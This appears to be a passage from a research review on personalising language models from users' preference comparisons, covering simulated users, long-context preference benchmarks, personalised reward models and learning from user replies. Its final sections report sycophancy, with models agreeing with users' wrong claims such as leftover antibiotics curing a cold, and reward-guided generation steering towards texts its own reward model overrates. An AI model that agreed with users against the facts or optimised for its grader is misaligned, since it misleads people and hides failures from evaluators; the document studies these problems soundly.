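These tasks show that even a simulation based on a detailed interview can reproduce a person's typical answers without reproducing how much they vary, though none of the tasks involves choosing between chatbot answers. A model trained on simulated users like these will have seen too few uncharacteristic choices.

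Simulated users aren't always overly consistent. The simulated students in Puech and colleagues' study repeated their choices only about 70% of the time. But a simulated user with a realistic amount of noise in its choices could still have the wrong preferences.

Simulated users also behave differently from real people in conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from a standard test in which an AI agent serves customers. The simulators were more cooperative than people, wrote in a more uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators rated the agents' work more favourably.

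In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the same test. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too poor on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so a personalised system that passes a simulated test could still serve some groups worse than others.

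An LLM judge can also misjudge a real user's satisfaction. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four judges on people's reactions to a tool that tailors research reports to a researcher's interests. Each judge received six examples, along with the papers and other material the user had seen, and predicted whether the user would like or dislike part of the tool's output. The researchers paired every disliked output with two liked ones, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four judges did better than this kind of fixed guess. FSPO's 82.6% came from a judge that had each synthetic user's full persona, which a service never has for a real customer.

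Measuring the gap directly requires matching simulated users with real ones. *PRISM-X* does this by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and having it rank the same four conversations the participant ranked. In a second version, the simulated user holds its own conversations first. FSPO's two tests have no such matching, so the users, the questions and the judge all differ between them.

### Does a preference last through a long conversation?

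So far, the new question has come right after the comparisons. In a real conversation, thousands of words on other subjects may separate them. The main tests of the effect of this gap use preferences that people express in conversation rather than bare comparisons.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark built from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. A user might say that they dislike jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose questions for which a standard answer would probably violate the preference. Between the preference and the question, they inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet checked each answer and passed it only if it respected the preference, didn't invent a different one and was still useful. The researchers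 checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and found errors in 5%.

With almost nothing in between, models followed the preference about 80% of the time. After five unrelated exchanges, the rate was below 30%. The table shows results for restaurant questions from three models released in 2024, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences:

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10 exchanges, reminder | 300 exchanges | 300 exchanges, reminder |
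|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, so if it helps, the model must have been able to find the preference but hadn't used it. This failure to use the preference was the main problem for Gemini after 10 exchanges. After 300, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they couldn't find the preference or couldn't apply it. Reminders also led some models to make up preferences or refuse to answer because they could not recall any.

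In one version of PrefEval, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. This is the closest the benchmark comes to learning from comparisons, and models did worse on it than when the user stated the preference directly. But the user usually also gives a reason, such as not being interested in documentaries, and preference labels never include one.

#### The 2026 benchmark

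*Towards Natural Personalization*, first published in March 2026, introduced RealPref, which tests newer models on less direct preferences. Its 100 synthetic users have ten preferences each, expressed in four ways. Someone who dislikes the gym might say so outright, mention it while discussing something else, or wonder aloud how anyone can face a treadmill every day. In the least direct version, the user is willing to try the gym in one conversation, struggles with it in a second, and enjoys a dance class in a third. No single conversation reveals the preference, so the model has to infer it from all three, much as it would from several comparisons.

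The relevant conversations contain enough clues to choose the right answer, since people who read only those conversations picked it from four options 98% of the time for remarks like the treadmill one and 96% of the time for preferences spread over several conversations. But when the models wrote answers with unrelated conversations mixed in, their scores fell as the history grew and as the preferences became less direct. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini got significantly worse with every increase in length. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not, probably because it made little use of the preferences even in short histories.

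Both the length of the history and the distance between the clues and the new question seem to matter. With 142,000 tokens in total, GPT-5 did worse when most of the unrelated text came after the last clue than when it was mixed in among the clues.

Stored summaries reduced the loss. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B either the five past exchanges most similar to the question or notes from Mem0, a system that extracts and stores information from conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored how well the answers recognised the user's preference, from 1 to 5. When users stated a preference directly, retrieved exchanges scored 4.45 and Mem0's notes scored 4.48. When the preference was spread over several conversations, retrieved exchanges scored 3.70 and Mem0's notes scored 4.29. Summaries may therefore be most useful when the evidence is scattered.

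The multiple-choice results are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the right option 56% of the time without seeing any conversation, compared with 25% for random guessing. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all tend to contain it, so the right one stands out.

Neither benchmark measures how quickly a model stops using comparisons as a conversation grows, and FSPO's tests don't include long conversations. A model might overlook a bare comparison more easily than a remark, because the comparison gives less information. But a service that stores a user's comparisons can place them just before every new question, though the model then has to process them again each time.

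#### From one topic to another

Both benchmarks also provide some evidence about new topics. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on four-fifths of PrefEval's 20 topics and tested it on the rest. The fine-tuned model followed preferences on the unseen topics better than the original model did with any prompting method tested, including retrieval of relevant exchanges. Training with gaps of 10 exchanges between the preference and the question also helped with gaps of 70. So a model can learn to apply users' preferences on topics outside its fine-tuning data. But each test preference concerned the same topic as its question, so the model never had to apply a preference from one topic to another.

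RealPref tests whether models can infer preferences that a user hasn't expressed. For example, one user likes quirky guesthouses, unusual make-up and street food, and the model has to work out that she would rather see independent films than blockbusters. All the models did worse on such questions than on preferences the user had expressed, though a reminder helped several of them considerably. However, the right answers are guesses. GPT-4.1 inferred the film preference from the others, and the researchers checked that the inference was reasonable. A real person with the same other tastes might love blockbusters, so the scores measure agreement with a plausible inference rather than with anyone's actual taste.

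### When tastes change

A comparison records what a user wanted on one day, and *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models notice when a preference has changed. It uses 83,024 ratings, given by 160 people over 13 weeks, to set how often and by how much life events change the preferences of simulated users. Each simulated user has six months of conversations, in which they mention the event but not the new preference.

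Two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the whole history, so the length of the history wasn't the problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The models had failed to infer the change from the conversations, and retrieval and memory systems did not fix this.

Models seem to do better when users state the new preference themselves. Zhao and colleagues placed a contradictory preference earlier in a conversation and tested whether the model followed the later one. The model followed it more often than when the earlier preference was on an unrelated subject, which may be because the contradiction drew attention to the topic.

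Comparisons have an advantage here because each new choice is evidence of the user's current taste. A system responds to a change in taste faster if it gives less weight to old choices. Suppose a user has picked the short answer eight times and then starts to want long ones, and each choice matches the user's taste 80% of the time. A system that weights all choices equally needs nine long choices in a row before it favours long answers. A system that allows a 5% chance before each choice that the user's taste has reversed will be about 98% sure of brevity after the eight short choices, 78% sure after one long choice and 43% sure after two, so it switches after two. But it will also switch by mistake more often, since a user who still wants brevity will pick the long answer in both of two given choices 4% of the time.

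FSPO doesn't train the model to favour recent choices, because its synthetic users never change and it draws their comparisons at random instead of in date order. A developer could account for a change in preference by keeping only the latest eight comparisons in the prompt. If a user used to choose short responses but chose long ones in the last five comparisons, the long choices would then outnumber the short ones five to three.

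A user's preferences can also depend on the situation without changing over time. The carpet user may want one sentence while cleaning a stain and a full explanation when reading about stains at leisure. Replacing the old comparisons after each switch would discard evidence that will soon be useful again. It would be better to record the situation for each choice and retrieve the comparisons that match the current situation.

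There is little evidence on how commonly a person's preferences depend on their circumstances. Among Puech and colleagues' simulated students, differences between questions accounted for about half of the variation in preferences, but the questions differed in type, not in the student's situation. *Towards Natural Personalization* leaves preferences that depend on circumstances to future work. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that a person's choice between the same two answers can change between occasions, but not whether a change in circumstances is the cause.

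## Does predicting a user's choices lead to better answers?

Most tests on real people's choices measure only how well a model predicts them. Helping someone with a carpet stain requires a written answer, but a reward model only gives scores, so a developer needs a way to use those scores to produce text.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several drafts and the user sees the one with the highest score. This stays close to ranking, but each reply costs several drafts. Reinforcement learning can instead train the language model towards high scores, which takes a lot of computation if the developer repeats it for every user. Reward-guided decoding avoids both costs by consulting the reward model during writing. At each step, it takes the tokens the language model considers most likely and picks the one with the highest total of

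log π(token | text so far) + λ r(token | text so far)

Here π is the language model's probability, r is the reward model's score, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the reply about the carpet has reached "Blot the stain with cold water". The language model gives a comma a probability of 50% and a full stop 30%, so their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20. The user's reward model, which gives higher scores to shorter replies, scores the full stop 1 and the comma 0. With λ at 1, the full stop's total is −0.20 and the comma's is −0.69, so the full stop is chosen and the reply ends. With λ at 0.2, the full stop's total drops to −1.00, so the comma is chosen and the reply continues.

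A reward model can rank finished answers well and still guide writing badly. It is normally trained on complete answers, but during writing it has to score fragments. The size of its scores matters too, because multiplying every score by ten would make the full stop win even with λ at 0.2, although all rankings would stay the same. Searching for high scores also tends to find texts that the reward model overrates, and a test on existing answers may never include such texts.

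Work on reward models in general suggests that the problem depends on how developers use the scores. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy on its benchmark is a good guide to results from best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy is necessary for good results but does not guarantee them. The evidence for personalised reward models is less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how benchmarks rank reward models with how the models rank by the results they produce. For a personalised benchmark based on PRISM, the rank correlation was 0.09 with best-of-N sampling and 0.14 with reinforcement learning, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The paper's own benchmark reached 0.26 and 0.37. The comparison covered only six reward models, so the differences between benchmarks could be due to chance.

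### Storing a user's taste outside the prompt

#### A learned vector

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, compresses a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z. A language model turns each question and answer into an embedding. A small network, the encoder, combines the two embeddings from each comparison, and an attention layer then combines all the comparisons. The encoder outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution over z rather than a single z, which can reflect uncertainty about the user. The reward model takes a z drawn from this distribution and the embedding of a new answer, and outputs a score.

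Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

E[ log p(choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from a fixed starting distribution p. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving each training user an isolated vector, which would leave the reward model untrained on vectors like those of new users.

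The method also uses this uncertainty to choose questions. In simulated robot tasks, it reached the same performance with half as many comparisons by picking those expected to reveal the most about z.

Those tasks also exposed the difficulty with the size of scores, which ranking accuracy alone would not have revealed. Comparisons don't fix a common scale, so the learned scores could be much larger for some users than for others, which made it hard to train one robot controller for everyone. Poddar and colleagues replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the alternatives. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, and using it improved the robots' performance.

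The robots acted on what the method had learned, for example by moving to the place a simulated user preferred. But the language experiments measured only ranking accuracy, which was 61.5% with four kinds of synthetic user, compared with 53.5% for a pooled model. The researchers did not test whether a language model could use the method's scores to write better answers.

#### A weighted sum of shared rewards

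Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each user with a set of weights. Their method, PReF, learns several base reward functions that all users share. User i's score for an answer y to a question x is

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹ φ¹(x, y) + λᵢ² φ²(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶ φᴶ(x, y)

Each φ is a shared function and each λ is the user's weight on it. Suppose one function measures brevity and another formality, and the carpet user's weights are 1.5 and 0.2. A short, casual answer with values of 1 and −1 scores 1.3, and a long, formal one with values of −1 and 1 scores −1.3. The gap of 2.6 means a 93% chance that the user picks the short answer.

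AMPLe uses a similar sum with attributes that are known in advance, whereas PReF learns its functions from choices. PReF arranges the training data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, approximates the table by multiplying a small set of numbers for each user by a small set for each pair. Further training then refines these starting values to predict the choices. When GPT-4 described what the functions learned from one dataset seemed to measure, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

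The functions stay fixed for a new user, so PReF only has to estimate the weights. The main experiments used six or eight weights. PReF chooses the pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain. With simulated users, 15 such pairs worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 pairs.

This design requires many people to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the participants and supply the missing judgements, 50 for each pair. Their PRISM results are therefore about simulated users with real people's profiles.

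With either method, a service can store a few numbers per user instead of thousands of words of past answers, but the developer needs training data from many identified users and a way to turn scores into text. PReF can represent only the preferences its shared functions cover, whereas a comparison in a prompt can show a preference nobody anticipated.

### PReF's trial with people

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 questions. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to estimate the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised one, and the volunteers didn't know the purpose had changed. They could choose neither answer, which counted as a tie.

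The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they used a form of best-of-N sampling. GPT-4o revised its ordinary answer many times, each time following a random pair of traits such as "concise" and "humorous". PReF then picked the revision that scored highest for that volunteer. The ordinary answer and the chosen revision both had to be a single, fairly short paragraph, so preferences about length could have little effect on the results.

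PReF's personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Treating all 420 judgements as independent would have given an interval about half as wide, so the reported one seems to account for correlation between judgements from the same person. This makes the result more solid evidence of an advantage than FSPO's p-value, although PReF's trial had fewer participants. The base functions were learned entirely from simulated users, but they also worked with real people.

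It is less clear that the advantage came from personalisation. Every personalised answer was a revision, and a second attempt may be better whoever it is written for. The volunteers were researchers at two neighbouring universities and may have shared tastes, so PReF could have won by picking a style that most of them liked. Showing each volunteer revisions picked with another volunteer's weights would have tested both explanations. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answers almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the few traits available may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

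#### Comparisons with other methods

The researchers also compared PReF with variational preference learning on simulated users who each had two traits. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred each method's answers to unpersonalised ones:

| Comparisons from the user | PReF | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% |

A learned vector can therefore improve written answers, at least for users this simple. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that in-context learning has trouble using many examples, but variational preference learning gives the language model a compressed vector instead of the comparisons. The result provides little evidence about a model that reads the comparisons as text.

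One test on the PRISM profiles compared PReF with instructions that participants had written for a chatbot. Answers that followed those instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time with five comparisons and 80.2% with ten. This gap may not mean that choices are more useful than a person's own instructions, because PReF had trained on choices by simulated users, and an LLM judge playing such users decided the win rates. The simulated users' profiles also contained much more than the instructions, including values and ratings of qualities such as creativity. PReF could learn how the simulation interpreted a whole profile, while the model given the instructions had only one part of it. The study did not test a model with the same five or ten comparisons in its prompt.

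### Do more accurate reward models write better?

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (December 2025), Rezk, Pan and colleagues examined whether ranking answers accurately leads to writing better ones. They used reward-guided decoding because they consider fine-tuning for each user too expensive and best-of-N sampling too slow.

The first measure, policy accuracy, is still a ranking test. It scores two finished answers with the formula from guided decoding and checks whether the one the user chose gets the higher total. A method with high reward accuracy but low policy accuracy loses information about the user before it generates any text.

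This happened to most methods on TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts in which users differ in simple matters of style. The reward models had 135 million parameters, and the largest language model they guided had 1.7 billion:

| Method on TL;DR | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE (a weighted sum, like PReF) | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
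| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model without guidance | – | 64.6% |

LoRE kept nearly all its accuracy, but the other methods in the table ranked answers less accurately with guidance than the language model did alone. Part of that drop may come from how the paper defines the scores. The unguided score averages over tokens, while the guided score sums over them, which tends to penalise long answers.

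Across the methods, the rank correlation between the two accuracies (Kendall's tau) was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. A tau of 0.31 means that the two accuracies rank about 65% of pairs of methods in the same order, and 0.08 means 54%, compared with 50% expected by chance. These values are imprecise because there were only eight methods to compare, but they give a developer little reason to choose a method by reward accuracy.

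#### Personalised models lost to a pooled one on PRISM

On PRISM, Rezk and colleagues used real participants' choices. A pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of new users' choices, while the seven personalised ones ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. These figures rest on a single test comparison for each of 139 users, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. An appendix reports results on all the test comparisons:

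| Reward model | One comparison per user | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL (places users and answers in a shared space) | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRE | 66.0% | 56.5% |

The pooled model still came first, but its lead over PReF fell to less than 2 points. The pooled model's 64.5% is much closer to what other studies have found on this dataset. The larger sample therefore supports the more modest conclusion that none of these methods gained anything from knowing about the user.

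PReF faced harder conditions in this comparison than in its original tests. Rezk and colleagues had to rebuild it to score one answer at a time, because guided decoding doesn't provide complete pairs. The real PRISM data also lack the overlapping judgements that PReF relies on, so the result shows only how well it performs without them.

The methods ranked differently when their reward models guided a language model. Variational preference learning had a policy accuracy of 63.8% to 66.4%, about the same as the pooled model's 64.5%, although its reward accuracy on the same users was much lower. Tau on PRISM was between 0.17 and 0.29.

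### Writing a researcher's own title

To test writing directly, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the title the researcher chose, so the test needs no judge.

For the comparisons, the preferred title is the researcher's own and the rejected one comes from another paper on a similar subject. Nobody chose between them. The models had up to about 49 such pairs for each of 126 new researchers, and the main experiment put eight in the prompt, either at random or by similarity to the new abstract. The language models were versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct:

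| ROUGE-1 on Pref-LaMP | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by a pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Best personalised reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Random examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

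Both kinds of prompt beat every reward-guided method on models with at least 3 billion parameters, though prompts with random examples led by only half a point on the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger models kept improving when the prompt held more than eight examples. The smallest model wrote worse titles with examples than without them.

#### Good rankers that wrote badly

Some methods that ranked titles accurately produced poor titles. At 3 billion parameters, a second pooled reward model, which averages its score over all tokens, had the highest policy accuracy of any guided method (78.0%). But titles generated with its guidance scored 36.4, more than 8 points below those from the unguided model.

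Other reward models differed widely in accuracy but led to almost identical results. The first pooled model ranked 85.0% of pairs correctly and LoRE 65.6%, yet both scored 45.1 at this size, probably because neither had much influence on the titles. The researchers set the strength of guidance partly by its effect on ROUGE-1, so they would have reduced the guidance from a reward model that made the titles worse.

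Across all the methods, reward accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with ROUGE-1 at every model size. The way the pairs were built may explain much of this. A rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract. This doesn't require knowing how a particular researcher likes to phrase titles, and a pooled model can learn to do it from everyone's data.

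Rezk and colleagues also show how a common kind of evaluation can hide such failures. They used each reward model to evaluate the titles it had helped to generate. GenARM, an unpersonalised reward model designed to score one token at a time, scored its guided titles above unguided ones in 100% of cases at 3 billion parameters, although the guided titles were 1.6 points worse by ROUGE-1. The guidance had steered generation towards titles that GenARM scores highly, so it looked successful when GenARM was also used for the evaluation.

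The researchers recommend putting similar examples in the prompt rather than using personalised reward models for language models of this size. Because ROUGE-1 rewards overlap with the words the user actually wrote, this advice is sounder for tools that write in a user's own voice than for tools whose answers the user only reads. Even for tools that write in the user's voice, ROUGE-1 is an imperfect measure, because a researcher might have been just as happy with a different title.

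### Why prompts can work when models ignore the labels

These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that reversing the labels in the prompt changed only 14% of a reward model's correct predictions. If models hardly use the labels, it is odd that prompts full of comparisons beat methods designed to learn from comparisons.

But the two studies set different tasks. In the reversal test, only the labels showed which user's taste applied. On Pref-LaMP, the preferred titles are examples of the text the model has to produce. A model could imitate patterns in those titles, such as frequent colons or a researcher's recurring technical terms, without using the fact that anyone preferred them. Similar examples would help most with vocabulary, which ROUGE-1 rewards.

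The two studies also used different models. The reward models in the reversal test had 0.5 or 1 billion parameters and further training that may have taught them shortcuts, while the prompted title-writers had no such training. At 0.5 billion parameters, examples in the prompt didn't help with titles either, so size might explain part of the difference. But the two studies share no model size at which prompting worked.

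Rezk and colleagues did not test prompts without labels or prompts with another researcher's titles, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what academic titles look like in general. A similar effect appeared in the PersonalLLM experiment, where even examples of a user's least favourite answers improved a small model's writing.

A deciding experiment would have the same language models write new answers from several versions of each prompt:

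| Version of the prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The user's comparisons with correct labels | The full method |
| The same comparisons with no labels | Whether the texts alone explain the gain |
| The same comparisons with reversed labels | Whether the writing follows the labels |
| Another user's comparisons with correct labels | Whether the gain is personal |

The users should choose between answers that other people or models wrote, so that the model can't do better by copying the users' own words. If the model writes answers of the same length whether the carpet user's labels are correct or reversed, it has learned only from the texts, not from the labels.

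Synthetic users with known rules would be enough to test the effect of reversing the labels. Real people would then have to judge blind whether answers written from correctly labelled comparisons suit them better than answers written without the labels. Running the test on models from 0.5 billion parameters up to current ones would show whether size makes the difference. Pref-LaMP is poorly suited to testing reversed labels because its rejected titles come from many different authors, so the reversed labels wouldn't describe a researcher with consistent taste.

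### Training on a user's reactions

Even a prompt that describes the user perfectly can fall short, because the model may not follow it fully. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on the prompt by training the model as a conversation goes on. The training uses the message a user sends after reading an answer, and needs neither comparisons nor a reward model.

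Suppose the carpet user receives a lecture on tannins and replies, "Just tell me what to do." The method gives the model the original question again, together with this reply, and recalculates the probability of every token in the lecture. For token i of the answer y, the training signal is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | question, reply, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

If the user's reply lowers the probability of the word "Tannins" from 20% to 2%, the signal is log(0.02/0.20) = −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. Tokens that become more probable get a positive signal. When the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

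The method depends on in-context learning, because there is a signal only if the model can understand the user's reply in its prompt. Training then stores the result in the weights, so later prompts don't have to include it.

In the main test of personalisation, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Its summaries beat those of the original model more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% of the time after 200. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that the trained model matched, and sometimes beat, the original model given the user's full profile in its prompt, including for some users with other combinations of tastes.

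This result shows that putting a correct description in the prompt doesn't always produce a model's best answers. But the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, both played the user and judged the answers, so training could teach the smaller model what this judge means by "casual", which the profile alone would not convey. The judge also had instructions to ignore factual correctness, so a summary could win on style despite being wrong. And a larger model might have followed the written profile more closely, leaving less for training to improve.

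The simulated replies were also more informative than choices, because the simulator had instructions to comment on how well each answer fitted the profile. A reply could include a direct request for a shorter answer, for example. Real users may say nothing, or complain about something else.

In another test, the simulated user's tastes switched to their opposites after 250 exchanges, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. A separate experiment introduced three compatible preferences one after another, each for 500 exchanges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as user and judge. The model learned the later preferences without losing the earlier ones.

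The drawback is that each user needs a separate set of changed weights, which prompting and PReF both avoid. The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 14,000 real conversations, which raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark with an LLM judge, from 49.3% to 51.9%. A model can therefore learn from real people's replies, but that experiment pooled everyone's conversations to train one model and did not test adaptation to any individual user.

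## Can a learned preference be applied too widely?

Kleine Buening and colleagues told their judge to ignore factual correctness, which makes sense when judging only the style of a summary. But people also ask factual questions, and a preference learned from other topics can push a model towards a wrong answer.

Suppose a user's comparisons are all about hobbies: a first watercolour, taking up the cello at 50, and a new vegetable bed. Each time, the user chose a warm, approving answer over a cooler one that raised doubts. The user then writes, "I've got a cold, so I'm taking my sister's leftover antibiotics. That should clear it up, shouldn't it?" Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, so answering well means disagreeing with the user.

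As with brevity and plain words, the comparisons can't separate warmth from agreement, because the same answer had both every time. Suppose a reward model adds up points for warmth, agreement and correctness, and gives 1 point for correctness whoever the user is. The hobby choices fit 1.5 points each for warmth and agreement exactly as well as they fit 3 points for warmth alone, but these two readings rank the answers about antibiotics differently:

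| Answer about the antibiotics | Score if warmth and agreement both count | Score if only warmth counts |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, and says it should work | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Warm, and explains why it won't | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Blunt, and explains why it won't | 1.0 | 1.0 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the false reassurance has a 62% chance of being preferred to the warm correction under the first reading and a 27% chance under the second. Questions about watercolours seldom call for a correction, so they are unlikely to produce a pair that shows which reading is correct.

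The user may also want agreement about everything. A model that predicted this user's choices perfectly would then endorse the antibiotics. It would also agree if the user insisted to a brother that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Both responses would count as correct under pairwise accuracy.

Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement with a user, and language models can easily treat agreement as part of being warm. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised challenges to the user. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the model FSPO started from, with a judge that followed such rules. Models trained to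 show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, against 36.9% for models trained towards its opposite. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers had picked these values because they expected the effect, and with randomly chosen values, agreement rose for some and fell for others. But LLM judges also supply the choices of many synthetic users, so a synthetic user who "likes supportive answers" could teach a model to agree when it shouldn't.

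### Agreement with the user

The experiments below put profiles, past conversations or stored memories in the prompt rather than labelled comparisons, so their numbers may not apply to comparisons. Comparisons usually reveal less about a person's beliefs, which gives a model less to agree with. But if a user repeatedly chooses answers that agree with them, the comparisons are direct evidence that the user likes agreement, and profiles seldom contain such evidence.

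Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 American students, about 90 questions each. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was at fault. The changes are in percentage points:

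| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile, which a model had summarised from the same conversations, usually had the larger effect. It also came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the facts about the student. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models, so some of the increase did not come from personal information.

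Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit unwarranted agreement with a particular synthetic user, and tested 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, which suggests the information has to be relevant to the question. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation followed the profile, agreement was only 2.4 points above the level with no personal information.

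The increase was 7.0 points when the user's claim had serious consequences and 6.9 when they were moderate. On average, the models were no better at disregarding the profile when a mistake would matter more.

### Factual accuracy

A stored memory can do more damage than the conversation it came from. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user expressed a plausible misconception in a short conversation, and a model later answered a multiple-choice question on which the misconception favoured a wrong option. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose that option on questions it had answered correctly without any context. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems:

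| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Each moral question had a strong consensus answer, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on them fell from 94.8% with no context to 55.7% with Mem0. The effect on science and medicine questions was small.

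Bensal and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to memory systems extracting short notes that tend to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's correction. On moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the assistant had been supportive and 42.1% when it had pushed back. It fell to 6.9% when the user had also accepted the correction. A summary of comparisons could lose context in a similar way, for example by recording that the user "likes to be agreed with" but not that every choice was about a hobby.

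*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors could spread to people who learn from a chatbot. Small language models with 1 or 3 billion parameters played students and asked larger models, with 7 to 32 billion, about facts they didn't know. Students whose teacher had a user's history in its prompt ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than those whose teacher had none. The effect on real learners could be smaller, because they might notice errors that the small models accept, or larger, because they might trust a familiar assistant more.

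*PersistBench* (2026) also tests whether a model defers to a user's claimed expertise. If the user with the cold is a nurse, a more technical answer might suit her, but antibiotics still won't treat her cold.

### Personal details where they don't belong

Applying a preference too widely can also be merely irritating. In *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a user who often talks about cooking asks how two web protocols, HTTP and HTTPS, differ, and the model should answer without mentioning food. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on such questions with no memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval of past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. The first score was almost guaranteed, because without memory the model had no record of the user's cooking to bring up. The lower scores with memory show how often the model included irrelevant details.

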